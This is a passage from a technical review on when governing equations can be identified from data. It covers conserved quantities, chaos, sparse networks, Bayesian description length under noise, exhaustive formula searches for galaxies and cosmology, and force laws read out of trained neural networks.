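The pendulum shows how little a regular motion can reveal. In the units used earlier, it obeys dω/dt = −sin θ, and its energy H = ½ω² − cos θ stays at −0.5 during a swing from rest at 60°. Since H + 0.5 is zero throughout that recording, the equation

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} = -\sin\theta + k\,(H + 0.5)$$

fits it perfectly for every value of k. The rivals disagree about other swings. For a pendulum released from rest at 90°, H = 0, so with k = 1 the initial acceleration is −0.5 instead of −1. Recording a second swing, of energy E, eliminates this family but not the one that uses (H + 0.5)(H − E), which is zero on both swings. Further factors deal with any finite number of recordings.

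Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) proved a general version in *When Is a System Discoverable from Data? Discovery Requires Chaos*. They call a system discoverable if at least one of its trajectories fits only one equation in the allowed class. If all analytic equations are allowed, no system with an analytic conserved quantity whose value differs between trajectories is discoverable. Every frictionless system that Schmidt and Lipson studied is therefore undiscoverable in this sense.

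If the allowed class is all continuous functions on some region of states, a system is discoverable from one trajectory exactly when it is topologically transitive, which means that for any two parts of the region, however small, some motion starting in the first eventually reaches the second. Such a system has a trajectory that comes arbitrarily close to every state in the region, and the values of a continuous function along that trajectory determine the function on the whole region.

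A system of analytic equations in d variables is discoverable if it is chaotic on an attractor (the set of states its motion settles on) whose Hausdorff dimension exceeds d − 1. Hausdorff dimension extends ordinary dimension to fractional values. An analytic function of three variables can be zero on a surface without being zero everywhere, but a surface has dimension 2. The Lorenz attractor has dimension about 2.06, so it cannot fit inside a surface, which proves that the Lorenz system is discoverable.

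The subtitle claims more than the theorems establish. Transitivity is weaker than chaos. For example, two steady oscillations whose frequencies have an irrational ratio eventually come close to every combination of phases, yet their motion is predictable. Shumaylov and colleagues also give a counterexample for analytic equations, a damped oscillation that spirals in towards rest. Every straight line through the rest point crosses the spiral infinitely often, and the crossings accumulate at that point. An analytic function that is zero at all these crossings must be zero along the whole line and, since this holds for every such line, zero everywhere. Friction therefore makes this oscillator discoverable in principle, although the crossings soon get too close to the rest point to measure.

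The uniqueness theorems assume exact observation of every variable for unlimited time. A separate result allows for noise, provided the library is finite and the system mixes its states fast enough. It bounds the likely error of a least-squares fit by a sum of three terms, proportional to the noise in the states, the noise in their rates of change, and 1/√T, where T is the length of the recording. Many other chaotic systems, including the Rössler system (estimated dimension 2.01), have not been proved discoverable because no rigorous lower bounds on their dimension are known.

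The theorems also do not rule out success on regular systems when the library is small. If the pendulum's library contained sin θ, cos θ, θ and ω but not ω², it could not express any multiple of H + 0.5, and a single swing would identify the equation. As with the colour neuron, relying on that uniqueness is only as justified as leaving out ω².

Shumaylov and colleagues argue that this problem has gone mostly unnoticed because benchmarks consist mainly of chaotic systems. In their experiments on Lorenz-96, a simplified weather model with an adjustable driving force, models predicted unfamiliar states accurately only when the force was strong enough to produce chaos. Success on the Lorenz equations is therefore poor evidence that a method will work on a system with regular motion, such as a machine or a pendulum.

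### Networks with few connections

In a linear system dx/dt = Ax, each of n variables changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of all the variables, with the weights given by the matrix A. Earlier theorems showed that almost all such systems are identifiable from a single trajectory. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) notes that "almost all" refers to matrices whose entries can all vary freely. The theorems therefore don't apply to sparse systems, where most entries are exactly zero.

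The simplest failure of identifiability involves two variables that nothing influences. If they stay at 2 and 4 throughout a recording, and a third variable grows at a rate equal to the first, then half the second variable would explain the same growth. Different starting values would not remove the ambiguity from a single recording, because the ratio between the two variables would still be constant. Two recordings with different ratios would distinguish the two explanations.

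Casolo and colleagues model sparsity by making each entry of A zero with probability p, independently of the others. A row is then entirely zero with probability pⁿ, and the chance of at least two such rows gives a lower bound on the chance that no single trajectory identifies the system:

$$P \ge 1 - (1 - p^n)^n - n\,p^n(1 - p^n)^{n-1}$$

For ten variables, this is about 91% when p = 0.9 and about 0.004% when p = 0.5. In large systems, it changes abruptly near p = 1 − ln(n)/n, where each variable has on average about ln(n) influences acting on it. With fewer influences, the system is almost certainly unidentifiable from one trajectory.

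Casolo and colleagues cite two gene networks that fall below this threshold, which is about seven links per gene for both. One, from a poplar tree, has 1,690 genes and a sparsity of about 0.997, or roughly five links per gene. The other, from the bacterium *E. coli*, has 1,222 genes and a sparsity of about 0.999, or roughly one link per gene. However, these networks show only which genes regulate which. A model of gene activity would normally also include the decay of each gene's product, which puts non-zero numbers on the diagonal of A. Different decay rates could remove the ambiguity, so the comparison probably overstates the problem for real cells.

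They also tested whether practical methods avoid the problem by preferring sparse answers. They generated random systems with 3 to 50 variables, fitted each trajectory with SINDy and with a neural network, and kept only the fits that reproduced the trajectory well. They then compared the zeros in the estimated and true matrices. The mismatch generally grew with sparsity for both methods. SINDy did better on small, extremely sparse systems, but only because its cutoff sets most coefficients to zero and most of the true ones were zero.

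### More recordings and incomplete ones

Many of these ties disappear when researchers can choose how the system starts. Pan and Bölcskei (2026), in *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data*, measure the distance between two equations by the largest gap between their solution sets over a given set of starting points. For linear equations, this distance is proportional to the difference between the coefficient matrices, up to constant factors, so different equations always have different solutions. The guarantee is weaker for a much broader class of equations, in which the rates of change vary without sudden jumps. If two of these equations differ by a small amount δ, their solutions may differ by only order δ². A difference of 0.01 between the equations might produce a difference of order 0.0001 in the recordings.

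Variety within a single recording can also help. *IDENT Review* (2025) reports that observations at two moments determine a linear equation with constant coefficients exactly when the solution contains enough Fourier modes, the simple waves of different lengths that add up to the solution. Leaving a variable unrecorded makes the equation harder to identify. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) gives examples with two interacting variables, only one of which is observed. In these examples, changing a parameter and rescaling the hidden variable to compensate leaves the observed variable unchanged.

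In *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026) search for laws by training networks built from functions such as sine and fractions of polynomials, with a penalty that favours small or few coefficients. They prove that as the measurements become complete and noiseless, the search approaches laws with the lowest penalty among those that fit the data, provided the networks can express a correct law. To prove that the search approaches the true law, they must also assume that only one law fits.

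Their experiments include a case of each kind. For u = (x + 2t)eᵗ, where the equation is unique, the program returned 1.006u + 2.116u_x − 0.005u_x² − 0.535 for u_t. The true answer is u + 2u_x, so the main coefficients are close, but the spurious constant is not small. For u = exp(x − t), where u_x equals u, it returned −0.982u − 0.016u_x. Any two coefficients that sum to −1 would fit this solution exactly. A penalty on the coefficients' absolute sizes does not break the tie, because −1 and 0, −0.5 and −0.5, and 0 and −1 all have the same total size. A reader who saw only the printed formula might conclude that u_x hardly matters, even though u_t = −u_x fits just as well. A rank check on the columns u and u_x would have shown the tie before the search started.

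## Formulas recovered from noisy data

When two equations share a solution, a recording of that solution fits both, however precise the instruments are. If the data are noisy, a wrong formula can also fit when its predictions differ from those of the true formula by less than the measurement error. Picking the formula with the smallest error doesn't help, because a long enough formula can pass through every data point, noise included. Any method for noisy data therefore needs a rule for how much better a longer formula must fit to be chosen over a shorter one.

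### Scoring formulas in nats

Bayesian symbolic regression takes this rule from probability theory. The user starts with a prior, which assigns each formula m a probability p(m) before anyone looks at the data D. Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of the formula given the data:

$$p(m \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid m)\,p(m)}{p(D)}$$

Here p(D | m) is the probability of the data under the formula, averaged over the possible values of its constants. The averaging penalises formulas with many constants, because most combinations of values fit badly.

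As Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, explain, ranking formulas by posterior probability is the same as ranking them by description length. An efficient code uses short messages for probable things, and something with probability p takes −ln p nats to state (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Stating the formula and then the data takes

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\ln p(m)}_{\text{the formula}} \; \underbrace{-\ln p(D \mid m, \hat\theta) + \frac{d+1}{2}\ln N}_{\text{the data, approximately}}$$

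where N is the number of data points, d is the number of constants and θ̂ is their best-fitting values. The formula with the shortest description has the highest posterior probability. A difference of 10 nats between two formulas means odds of about 22,000 to 1.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo base their prior on how often each operation, such as addition or sine, appears in a collection of published formulas. Their program, the Bayesian machine scientist, makes small random changes to a formula and accepts or rejects each one, so that over a long run it visits each formula in proportion to its posterior probability. It therefore returns a sample of plausible formulas as well as a single best one.

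The prior matters less as data accumulate, because the fit term grows in proportion to N while −ln p(m) stays fixed. As N grows, the probability that the method selects the true formula approaches 1, provided that the prior doesn't exclude it. Other selection rules lack this guarantee. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated data from the constant 31 plus noise and gave them to PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program, with its default settings. PySR returned a more complicated formula every time. It selects the length at which the fit improves most sharply over shorter formulas, so it can never select the shortest formula, which has no shorter one to improve on. The Bayesian program found the constant every time, but the test favored it because its prior ranks constants among the most probable formulas.

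### When a constant scores better than the true formula

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, studied how much noise a finite data set can contain before the true formula becomes impossible to recover. They drew two formulas from the prior and used them to generate data sets of 25 to 400 points, with two inputs chosen at random between −2 and 2. They added Gaussian noise at many levels, made 40 data sets for each level, and ran the Bayesian machine scientist on each one. They counted the true formula as learnable from a data set if no formula the machine scientist sampled had a shorter description.

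In tests on 100 data points generated from one formula, that formula always had the shortest description when the noise was low. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6, other formulas had shorter descriptions on some data sets, and above 2 they did on nearly all. Above about 3, most of the sampled formulas were constants or almost as simple. The share of learnable data sets fell abruptly as noise increased, and the drop came at higher noise when there were more points.

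A comparison of just two candidates explains most of this. One is the true formula, and the other is the trivial model, the formula with the highest prior probability, which here is a constant. Let s² be the variance of the noise and v the variance of the true formula's values over the inputs. The true formula leaves errors with variance s², whereas the constant leaves errors with variance s² + v. The constant's description is therefore longer by

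$$\frac{N}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{v}{s^2}\right) - C, \qquad C = \ln\frac{p(\text{constant})}{p(\text{true})} + \frac{d-1}{2}\ln N$$

C is the extra length needed to state the true formula and its constants instead of a single constant. As the noise grows, the true formula's advantage in fit shrinks towards zero but C stays the same, so at some noise level the single constant must score better than the true formula.

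Suppose there are 100 points and C is 10 nats. The two descriptions are equally long when 50 ln(1 + v/s²) = 10. This gives v/s² = e^0.2 − 1 ≈ 0.22, so the standard deviation of the noise is about 2.1 times that of the signal.

| Noise ÷ signal (standard deviations) | Advantage of the true formula in fit | Result after subtracting 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7 nats | true formula ahead by 24.7 |
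| 2 | 11.2 nats | true formula ahead by 1.2 (odds of about 3 to 1) |
| 2.1 | 10 nats | tie |
| 3 | 5.3 nats | constant ahead by 4.7 (odds of about 110 to 1) |

With 400 points and the same C, the two formulas tie when the noise is 4.4 times the signal, so quadrupling the data roughly doubles the noise the method can tolerate. The calculation gives an upper limit, because a third formula may overtake the true one at a lower noise level, but it was close to the transition observed in the experiments.

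Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that above this noise level no method can learn the true formula from the data alone. They rely on a theorem that Bayesian selection has the best average performance when the true formulas come from the prior. Another program could still give the right answer in some cases. For example, one that always returned sin x would be right whenever the true formula was sin x. The threshold also depends on the prior. If knowledge of the subject reduced C from 10 nats to 2, the tie in the example would move from 2.1 to about 5 times the signal. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues accept that a different prior would change the numbers, but point out that every prior ranks some formula highest, and the same argument applies whenever that formula isn't the true one.

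Predictive accuracy does not show that the threshold has been crossed. Well above the threshold, the selected formula predicted new data about as well as any formula could, because nearly all the error came from noise. Predictions were clearly worse than the best achievable only near the threshold. A constant formula can therefore pass a test on withheld data even when the true formula is not constant.

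More data can overcome noise, but it cannot distinguish two equations that make identical predictions for the states a system visits. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, measure the gap between two differential equations by D, the average squared difference between their predicted rates of change over those states. The number of samples needed to tell the equations apart grows in proportion to the error variance divided by D. If D is zero, no number of samples is enough, and rank checks can reveal this in advance. They tested this on Lorenz-84, a simplified model of the atmosphere. When the system had settled into a steady state, SINDy and PySR recovered its equations poorly even with only the true terms to choose from. When the system oscillated weakly, restricting SINDy to the true terms raised its average recovery score from 0.64 to a perfect 1. But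 when they removed every true term from SINDy's library of candidate terms, it still predicted withheld data perfectly on two of the five recordings of that oscillation.

### The Rashomon set near the threshold

According to Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, when noise is low, all the formulas with nearly the shortest description resemble the true one, so it matters little which of them a program returns. Near the threshold, this group of formulas, called the Rashomon set, becomes varied, and its members describe the same data in incompatible ways. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues saw signs of this in their experiments. Around the transition, especially in small data sets, the best description was on average shorter than the descriptions of both the true formula and the constant, so other formulas must have scored better than either. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo add that a varied Rashomon set seems to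 be the norm for real data.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise enlarges the Rashomon set, and that a large enough set is likely to contain simple models if simple models can approximate the complex ones well. This helps anyone who wants a readable model that predicts well, but it also means that a short formula's good fit to noisy data is weak evidence that the process behind the data is simple.

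Some conclusions hold across most of the sampled formulas. In *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues (2026) count how often each variable appears in those formulas. They simulated two quantities, x and y, where x influences y but y does not influence x, and recorded 2,000 steps at each of four noise levels. The program recovered the exact formula for x at only one level, a moderate one. At the lowest level, x varied too little to reveal the formula's full shape, and the two highest levels were above the threshold. The counts still identified the correct influences at all four levels. Even at the highest noise level, where the count for a real influence was lowest, the variable appeared in 74% of the sampled formulas.

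A claim about which variables matter can therefore be well supported even when the formula is not. The evidence comes from a simulation in which the program had access to every relevant variable. As the noise grows without limit, these counts become uninformative too.

### Twenty-two million formulas for galaxies

A random search may miss the best formula, which makes its failures hard to interpret. Exhaustive symbolic regression removes this uncertainty by generating every formula up to a given length from a chosen set of operators, fitting the constants in each, and ranking them all by description length. Formula length is measured in nodes, one for each operator, variable or constant, so θ₀ + √x has four. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) describes a test of six programs on 100,000 noiseless points from the bell curve of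 the normal distribution. Only the exhaustive search and one other program found the curve, and the other program returned an unnecessarily long version. The processor time for an exhaustive search grows exponentially with formula length, and ten nodes already take about 200 hours.

In *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation* (2023), Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira applied the method to a disputed question in astronomy. Astronomers can use a galaxy's visible stars and gas to calculate g_bar, the gravitational acceleration that ordinary matter should produce at each distance from the centre. The galaxy's rotation gives the actual acceleration, g_obs, which exceeds g_bar where both are small. The usual explanation is unseen dark matter, while a rival theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), changes the laws of motion or gravity at very low accelerations. For 153 late-type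 galaxies (spirals and irregulars), plots of g_obs against g_bar follow a curve that *One Law To Rule Them All* (2016) calls "remarkably tight".

MOND requires g_obs to equal g_bar at high accelerations and to be proportional to √g_bar at low ones. It leaves the formula in between open, and astronomers have proposed several. One is

$$g_{\text{obs}} = \frac{g_{\text{bar}}}{1 - \exp\!\left(-\sqrt{g_{\text{bar}}/g_0}\right)}$$

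where g₀ is the acceleration at which the behaviour changes.

Desmond and colleagues fitted about 22.4 million formulas of up to nine nodes to 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. At least 17 of these formulas had shorter descriptions than any of the accepted formulas. The best one's description was 58 nats shorter than that of the formula above and 34 nats shorter than that of a double power law, a flexible curve with four constants. Most of the leading formulas made g_obs proportional to g_bar at high accelerations, but few had the square-root behaviour that MOND requires at low accelerations.

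The researchers tested this apparent evidence against MOND by running the same search on simulated data, which they generated from the formula above with the same values of g_bar and the same measurement errors as in the real data. Fifteen formulas scored better than the true one, and the best was ahead by 6.3 nats, or odds of more than 500 to 1. In seven of the top ten, g_obs approached about 0.64 g_bar at high accelerations, although the correct multiple was 1. The error was more than 100 times the stated uncertainty of about 0.003, which covered only the constant and not the choice of formula.

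A second simulation used a version of MOND that includes the gravitational effect of surrounding galaxies. The true formula had 59 nodes, far too many for the search to reach, so the researchers scored it separately. It fitted the data almost as well as the best short formula, within 2 nats, but describing its structure took 140 nats, compared with 14.5 for the short formula. Its overall score was 130 nats worse, almost entirely because of its length.

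Desmond and colleagues concluded that the galaxy data can neither establish MOND nor rule it out. The measurements cover too narrow a range of accelerations, with errors too large to determine how gravity behaves at either end. They recommend extending the range, for example by using the bending of light to measure gravity in the faint outskirts of galaxies. They also say that more measurements of the same kind would not put the true formula at the top of the simulated ranking. The guarantee that description length finds the true formula given enough data assumes a correct model of the errors, and theirs was an approximation that they found to be slightly biased.

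The posterior probabilities for the real data need similar caution. The top formula received 93% of the probability, and the top five together received almost all of it. These probabilities cover only formulas of up to nine nodes, and descriptions were still getting shorter when the search reached that limit. The top six formulas also have a sudden kink that matches no visible feature of the data. The calculation probably exaggerates the differences between formulas too, because it treats all the measurements as independent even though those from the same galaxy share some of their errors.

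### What simplicity can decide

Preferring short formulas is a good way to avoid fitting noise. In *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023) generated noisy data from five known formulas and ranked every candidate formula with up to eight nodes. Ranking by fit alone never put the true formula in the top two. Ranking by description length identified the simplest of the five, √x, every time, and did well on most of the others given enough data.

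If two formulas give the same probability to every possible data set, the odds between them stay at the prior odds, however many observations are made. A preference for simplicity will still select one, as it selected the one-way wave equation over the Korteweg–de Vries equation, but the choice comes entirely from the prior. The guarantee about unlimited data doesn't apply, because it requires the data to eventually favour the true formula.

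The prior in turn depends on the set of operators. The exhaustive searches penalize a formula with k nodes and n distinct symbols by k ln n nats. If the set includes the tangent, tan x has two nodes and two symbols, for a penalty of 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.4 nats. Otherwise the search must use sin x / cos x, which has five nodes and four symbols, for a penalty of 5 ln 4 ≈ 6.9 nats. Leaving out the tangent therefore makes the prior probability of the same function 256 times lower.

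The expansion of the universe shows how much the choice of selection rule can matter. In standard cosmology, the Friedmann equation gives the square of the expansion rate as θ₀ + θ₁x³, where x = 1 + z and the redshift z measures how much the universe has stretched a distant object's light. Bartlett and colleagues ranked formulas for the squared expansion rate using 1,590 supernovae and six selection rules, four of which appear below.

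| Selection rule | Top formula | Friedmann equation in the top four? |
|---|---|---|
| PySR's rule | θ₀x | no |
| Description length | θ₀xˣ | no |
| Description length, with a prior learned from scientific equations | (2x² + 1)/θ₀ | yes, fourth |
| Bayesian probability, with the same learned prior | θ₀^(1/(θ₁ + 2x)) | yes, fourth |

θ₀xˣ scored about 5 nats better than the Friedmann equation on description length. Desmond explains that the two are very similar at low redshift. If matter makes up a third of the universe's energy and both formulas equal 1 today, θ₀xˣ gives 1.1105 at z = 0.1 and the Friedmann equation gives 1.1103. At z = 10, they give about 285 billion and 444. The supernova data do not settle the choice between them, but evidence about the early universe would do so immediately.

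Defenders of simplicity can reply that the prior need not be arbitrary, because users can learn one from past successes. Bartlett and colleagues trained a simple language model on 161 scientific equations to estimate which operators tend to appear inside which others. By symbol count, sin x₁ + sin x₂ and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) are equally complex, although physicists meet the first kind of expression far more often. The learned prior removed xˣ from the top four and moved the Friedmann equation up to fourth place, even though it was not in the training set.

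The reply has some force, but the learned prior has its own biases. On the √x benchmark it did worse than plain description length, often ranking the true formula third, probably because general powers are more common than square roots in the training equations. It also favored dividing by a constant over multiplying by a constant, by 0.41 nats, a difference with no physical meaning. In *Are you sure?*, a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, Reuter and Olivetti de Franca (2026) warn that such priors are sensitive to the choice of equations and can prevent a search from exploring reasonable new expressions.

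Learned priors can also make an argument circular. Theories of cosmic inflation, a proposed burst of expansion just after the Big Bang, differ in a function called the potential, which only three measured numbers constrain. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) compared rankings with and without a learned prior. Desmond reports that plain description length selected exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which has a short description because it repeats one operator. A prior trained on published theories of inflation gave more familiar results, but these depended on which operators were allowed: θ₀(θ₁ + (ln φ)²) with one set and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) with another. Such a prior ranks formulas higher when they resemble published theories, so a high rank is not independent evidence for those theories. *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing* (2026) avoids this circularity by training the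 prior on general physics equations, but that prior relies on the assumption that dark matter follows similar patterns.

Calibrating a prior properly would require checking how often the top-ranked formula is right on problems that resemble the real one but have known answers. The simulated galaxies were a small test of this kind, and the top-ranked formula was wrong in both simulations.

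## Force laws extracted from networks trained on moving bodies

Symbolic regression can be applied to data from a neural network instead of an instrument. Researchers train a network to predict how bodies move, record its internal values, and search for a formula that reproduces them. Measurement noise is not a problem, because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. But the internal values have no names or units, and many different sets of them can lead to the same prediction. A formula can therefore fit the recorded values perfectly and still describe only one arbitrary encoding.

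### Formulas for the messages between particles

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained graph networks on simulations of four or eight particles that push or pull on one another. For each pair of particles, a small neural network called the message function takes their masses, charges and positions and outputs a list of numbers, the message. The graph network adds up the messages each particle receives. A second small network, the node function, predicts the particle's acceleration from this sum and the particle's own properties.

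The network's design resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which a body's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. However, the training rewards only correct accelerations, so the messages need not be forces.

After training, the researchers recorded 5,000 messages, took the component that varied most, and searched for a formula in the masses, charges, displacements and distance r. Splitting the network into parts made the search feasible. When they gave the search program the raw data for all the particles at once, it found only meaningless formulas that fitted badly. For particles attracting each other by gravity in three dimensions, the search on the messages returned

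$$\text{message} \approx \frac{0.021\,m_2\,\Delta x - 0.077\,m_2\,\Delta y}{r^3}$$

Here m₂ is the mass of the particle that exerts the force, and m₁ is the mass of the particle being pulled. The true force has components proportional to m₁m₂Δx/r³, m₁m₂Δy/r³ and m₁m₂Δz/r³, so the formula has the right dependence on distance. But it mixes two components and omits m₁.

### Why the force is determined only up to a linear map

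If each message e is the force F multiplied by an invertible matrix W, the messages to one particle add up to W times the net force. The node function can then recover the net force exactly by multiplying this sum by W⁻¹.

For example, W might replace the two components of each force with their sum and difference. The forces (3, 1) and (−1, 2) then become the messages (4, 2) and (1, −3), which add up to (5, −1). Half the sum and half the difference of 5 and −1 give the true net force, (2, 3). Every invertible W leads to the same accelerations, so no amount of acceleration data can determine which one the network uses. W can also reverse every sign, so a formula for the messages does not by itself show whether particles attract or repel.

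W can also depend on the particle that receives the message, because the node function takes that particle's properties as input. This is why m₁ is missing from the message above. The message is proportional to the force divided by m₁, which is an acceleration, so the node function does not have to divide by the mass. A reader who mistook the message for the force would conclude that gravity pulls equally hard on light and heavy bodies. Substituting the message formula into a formula for the node function, as the full method does, removes the ambiguity because W cancels.

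Cranmer and colleagues also argue that, under certain conditions, a linear map is the only freedom. Let g be the node function for a given particle, ignoring its mass, and suppose that its predictions are perfect for any number of neighbours. With one neighbour, g(e₁) = F₁. With two,

$$g(e_1 + e_2) = F_1 + F_2 = g(e_1) + g(e_2)$$

A continuous function with this property is linear. If the messages have as many components as the force and g is invertible, each message must be a linear function of the force. The factor 1/r³ appears in every component of the force, so it also appears in every component of the message. The inverse-square law is therefore identifiable from the messages even though the force itself is not.

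### Removing the spare components

The argument fails if messages have more components than the force. A network could send the pair (F + h, h), where h is any function of the two particles. The node function could then recover F by subtracting the second part from the first, but a formula for either part alone would not reveal F.

Cranmer and colleagues compared four ways of training the network, using four force laws in two and three dimensions. They measured how well a linear combination of the true force components matched the main message components (R² = 1 is a perfect match) and checked whether symbolic regression recovered the law.

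| Training | Match to the true force (R²) | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 100 components | 0.000 to 0.036 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck: 2 or 3 components, as many as the force has | 0.947 to 1.000 | 8 of 8 |
| L1: 100 components, with a penalty on their absolute size | 0.977 to 1.000 for six systems, below 0.005 for two | 6 of 8 |
| KL: 100 noisy components, with a penalty on the information they carry | 0.185 to 0.883 | 4 of 8 |

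Predictive accuracy did not reflect these differences. For springs in two dimensions, the standard, bottleneck and L1 networks had test errors of 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045. For charged particles in three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest error, but its messages had an R² of 0.002 with the force, compared with 0.980 for the bottleneck network.

The bottleneck works by excluding networks that encode the force in other ways. Its perfect record is good evidence that the method can extract force laws from networks designed to make them readable, but it does not show that the standard networks compute forces in some hidden form. The user must also know how many components the force has. The L1 penalty avoids this requirement, but it failed on both systems of charged particles.

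Cranmer and colleagues also trained networks to output an energy and differentiated it to get the accelerations. Adding any function of the masses and charges to the energy leaves the motion unchanged, and the formula found for charged particles contained such terms alongside the correct q₁q₂/r. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) also applies a formula search to a learned potential energy. Other researchers have searched for formulas in the MLP blocks of a specially built transformer.

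A formula can also predict more accurately than the network it came from. Cranmer and colleagues trained a network to predict how much matter surrounds clumps of dark matter, withholding the densest fifth of the data. On the withheld clumps, the network's average error was 0.142, while the extracted formula, with its constants refitted to the training data, had an error of 0.089. The lower error counts in favour of the formula as astronomy, but the formula is a weaker explanation of the network, because the two must disagree on many of the withheld clumps for their errors to differ so much.

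### A transformer that predicts orbits

A transformer has no messages that add up like forces, so researchers must choose another way to extract a force from it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and trained the network to predict the next position from the earlier ones. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of that from repeating the last known position.

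To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², the researchers fine-tuned it, continuing to train all its weights on a small amount of data so that it would output the gravitational force. They reasoned that a network that already tracked masses, distances and velocities should generalize correctly from a few examples. When they gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

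For the formula search, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, each with one planet and one star. They then ran PySR on 1,000 of its predictions at a time, giving it the true values of m₁ (the planet's mass), m₂ (the star's mass) and r. The candidate library contained addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sine, cosine and the exponential, which is enough to write Newton's law well within the size limit. Five samples, which the paper calls galaxies, gave five different formulas:

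| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

As a control, Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with an "oracle" that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar labelled examples. The same search on the oracle's predictions returned Newton's law for all five samples. When they trained another transformer only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, the search returned m₁/exp(r).

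The paper concludes that the transformer extrapolates "as if it constructs different laws for each sample". The design does not support that conclusion. According to the paper's appendix, each of the five samples was a new random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The network therefore computed the same function of its inputs every time. The formulas differ because the search was sensitive to which points were drawn.

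The formulas suggest that no short expression fitted well. The simulated planets had masses between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, probably in units of the sun's mass. If PySR received the masses in those units, the formula for the second sample is effectively constant, varying by less than one part in 100,000. In the fourth formula, 1/m₁ ranges from 1,000 to 10 million, so the sine jumps almost at random between planets of similar mass. PySR's usual selection rule would have returned a longer formula even if a constant was the best answer.

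### Replies from 2026

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the network's weights and predicted the force with a linear probe, a fitted weighted sum of the network's internal values. Across 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A linear fit to the raw positions reached 0.45, so most of the probe's success depended on the network's processing.

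They blame fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That may explain the failure on our own solar system, but Vafa and colleagues obtained their formulas after fine-tuning on systems whose star masses varied.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues' networks predicted the next state of a simulated supernova badly, and a linear probe for the energy was off by about 140% on average. Full fine-tuning reduced this error to 18%, probably because the network learned the new task from the labels.

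Their evidence for Newton's law is weaker than their evidence against fine-tuning. A correlation of 0.91 does not establish how force depends on distance. For distances spread evenly between 1 and 10, even 1/r and 1/r² have a correlation of 0.96. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave three ranked formulas:

- 1/(1/r + 1.16)
- sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48))
- 0.1/r² plus a sine term

The force grows with distance in the first formula, and in the second it grows until r is about 22. Internò and colleagues label the 0.1/r² term in the third formula "recovered physics" and the sine term "residual noise", but someone who did not already know Newton's law would have no reason to divide the formula that way.

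Vafa and colleagues had already given a reason not to rely on probes. If many quantities can be read from a network's internal values, a probe cannot show which of them the network uses. An intervention that changes the internal values along the probe's direction, as if the force were stronger, could help by showing whether the predicted orbit bends more sharply.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggest another explanation for the failure. Vafa and colleagues' network represents each of its 7,000 coordinate bins as a list of numbers, and a linear fit to those lists recovered the bins' true positions with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents positions this poorly cannot calculate distances accurately, and so cannot calculate gravity. But they tested only the network's input stage, and later layers may represent positions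 more accurately.

They also trained new transformers on exact coordinates instead of bins. When a network received only the two latest positions, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) but the dimensions of the elliptical orbit less well (about 0.9). When it received 100 positions, probes recovered the ellipse better (about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The networks that received more positions also predicted orbits more accurately. A network can therefore follow a compact rule that a search for a force law would miss, such as fitting an ellipse and continuing along it, without calculating a force.

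Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested how well similar transformers learn forces from 25 labelled points per orbit. They scored the predicted force directions from −1 (opposite) to 1 (correct). A plain transformer averaged 0.337. The best of nine designs averaged 0.544. It used positions relative to the star and an extra training objective about how its internal values change over time. A different design predicted orbits most accurately, so accuracy at predicting orbits is a poor guide to how easily researchers can read forces from a network, although the force results come from a single training run of each design.

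### What a wrong formula can mean

A nonsensical formula has at least three possible explanations. The predicted forces may follow no compact law, or they may follow one that the search missed. The readout (the fine-tuning or probe that produces the forces) may also not be identifiable, meaning that another equally reasonable readout of the same network would give different forces.

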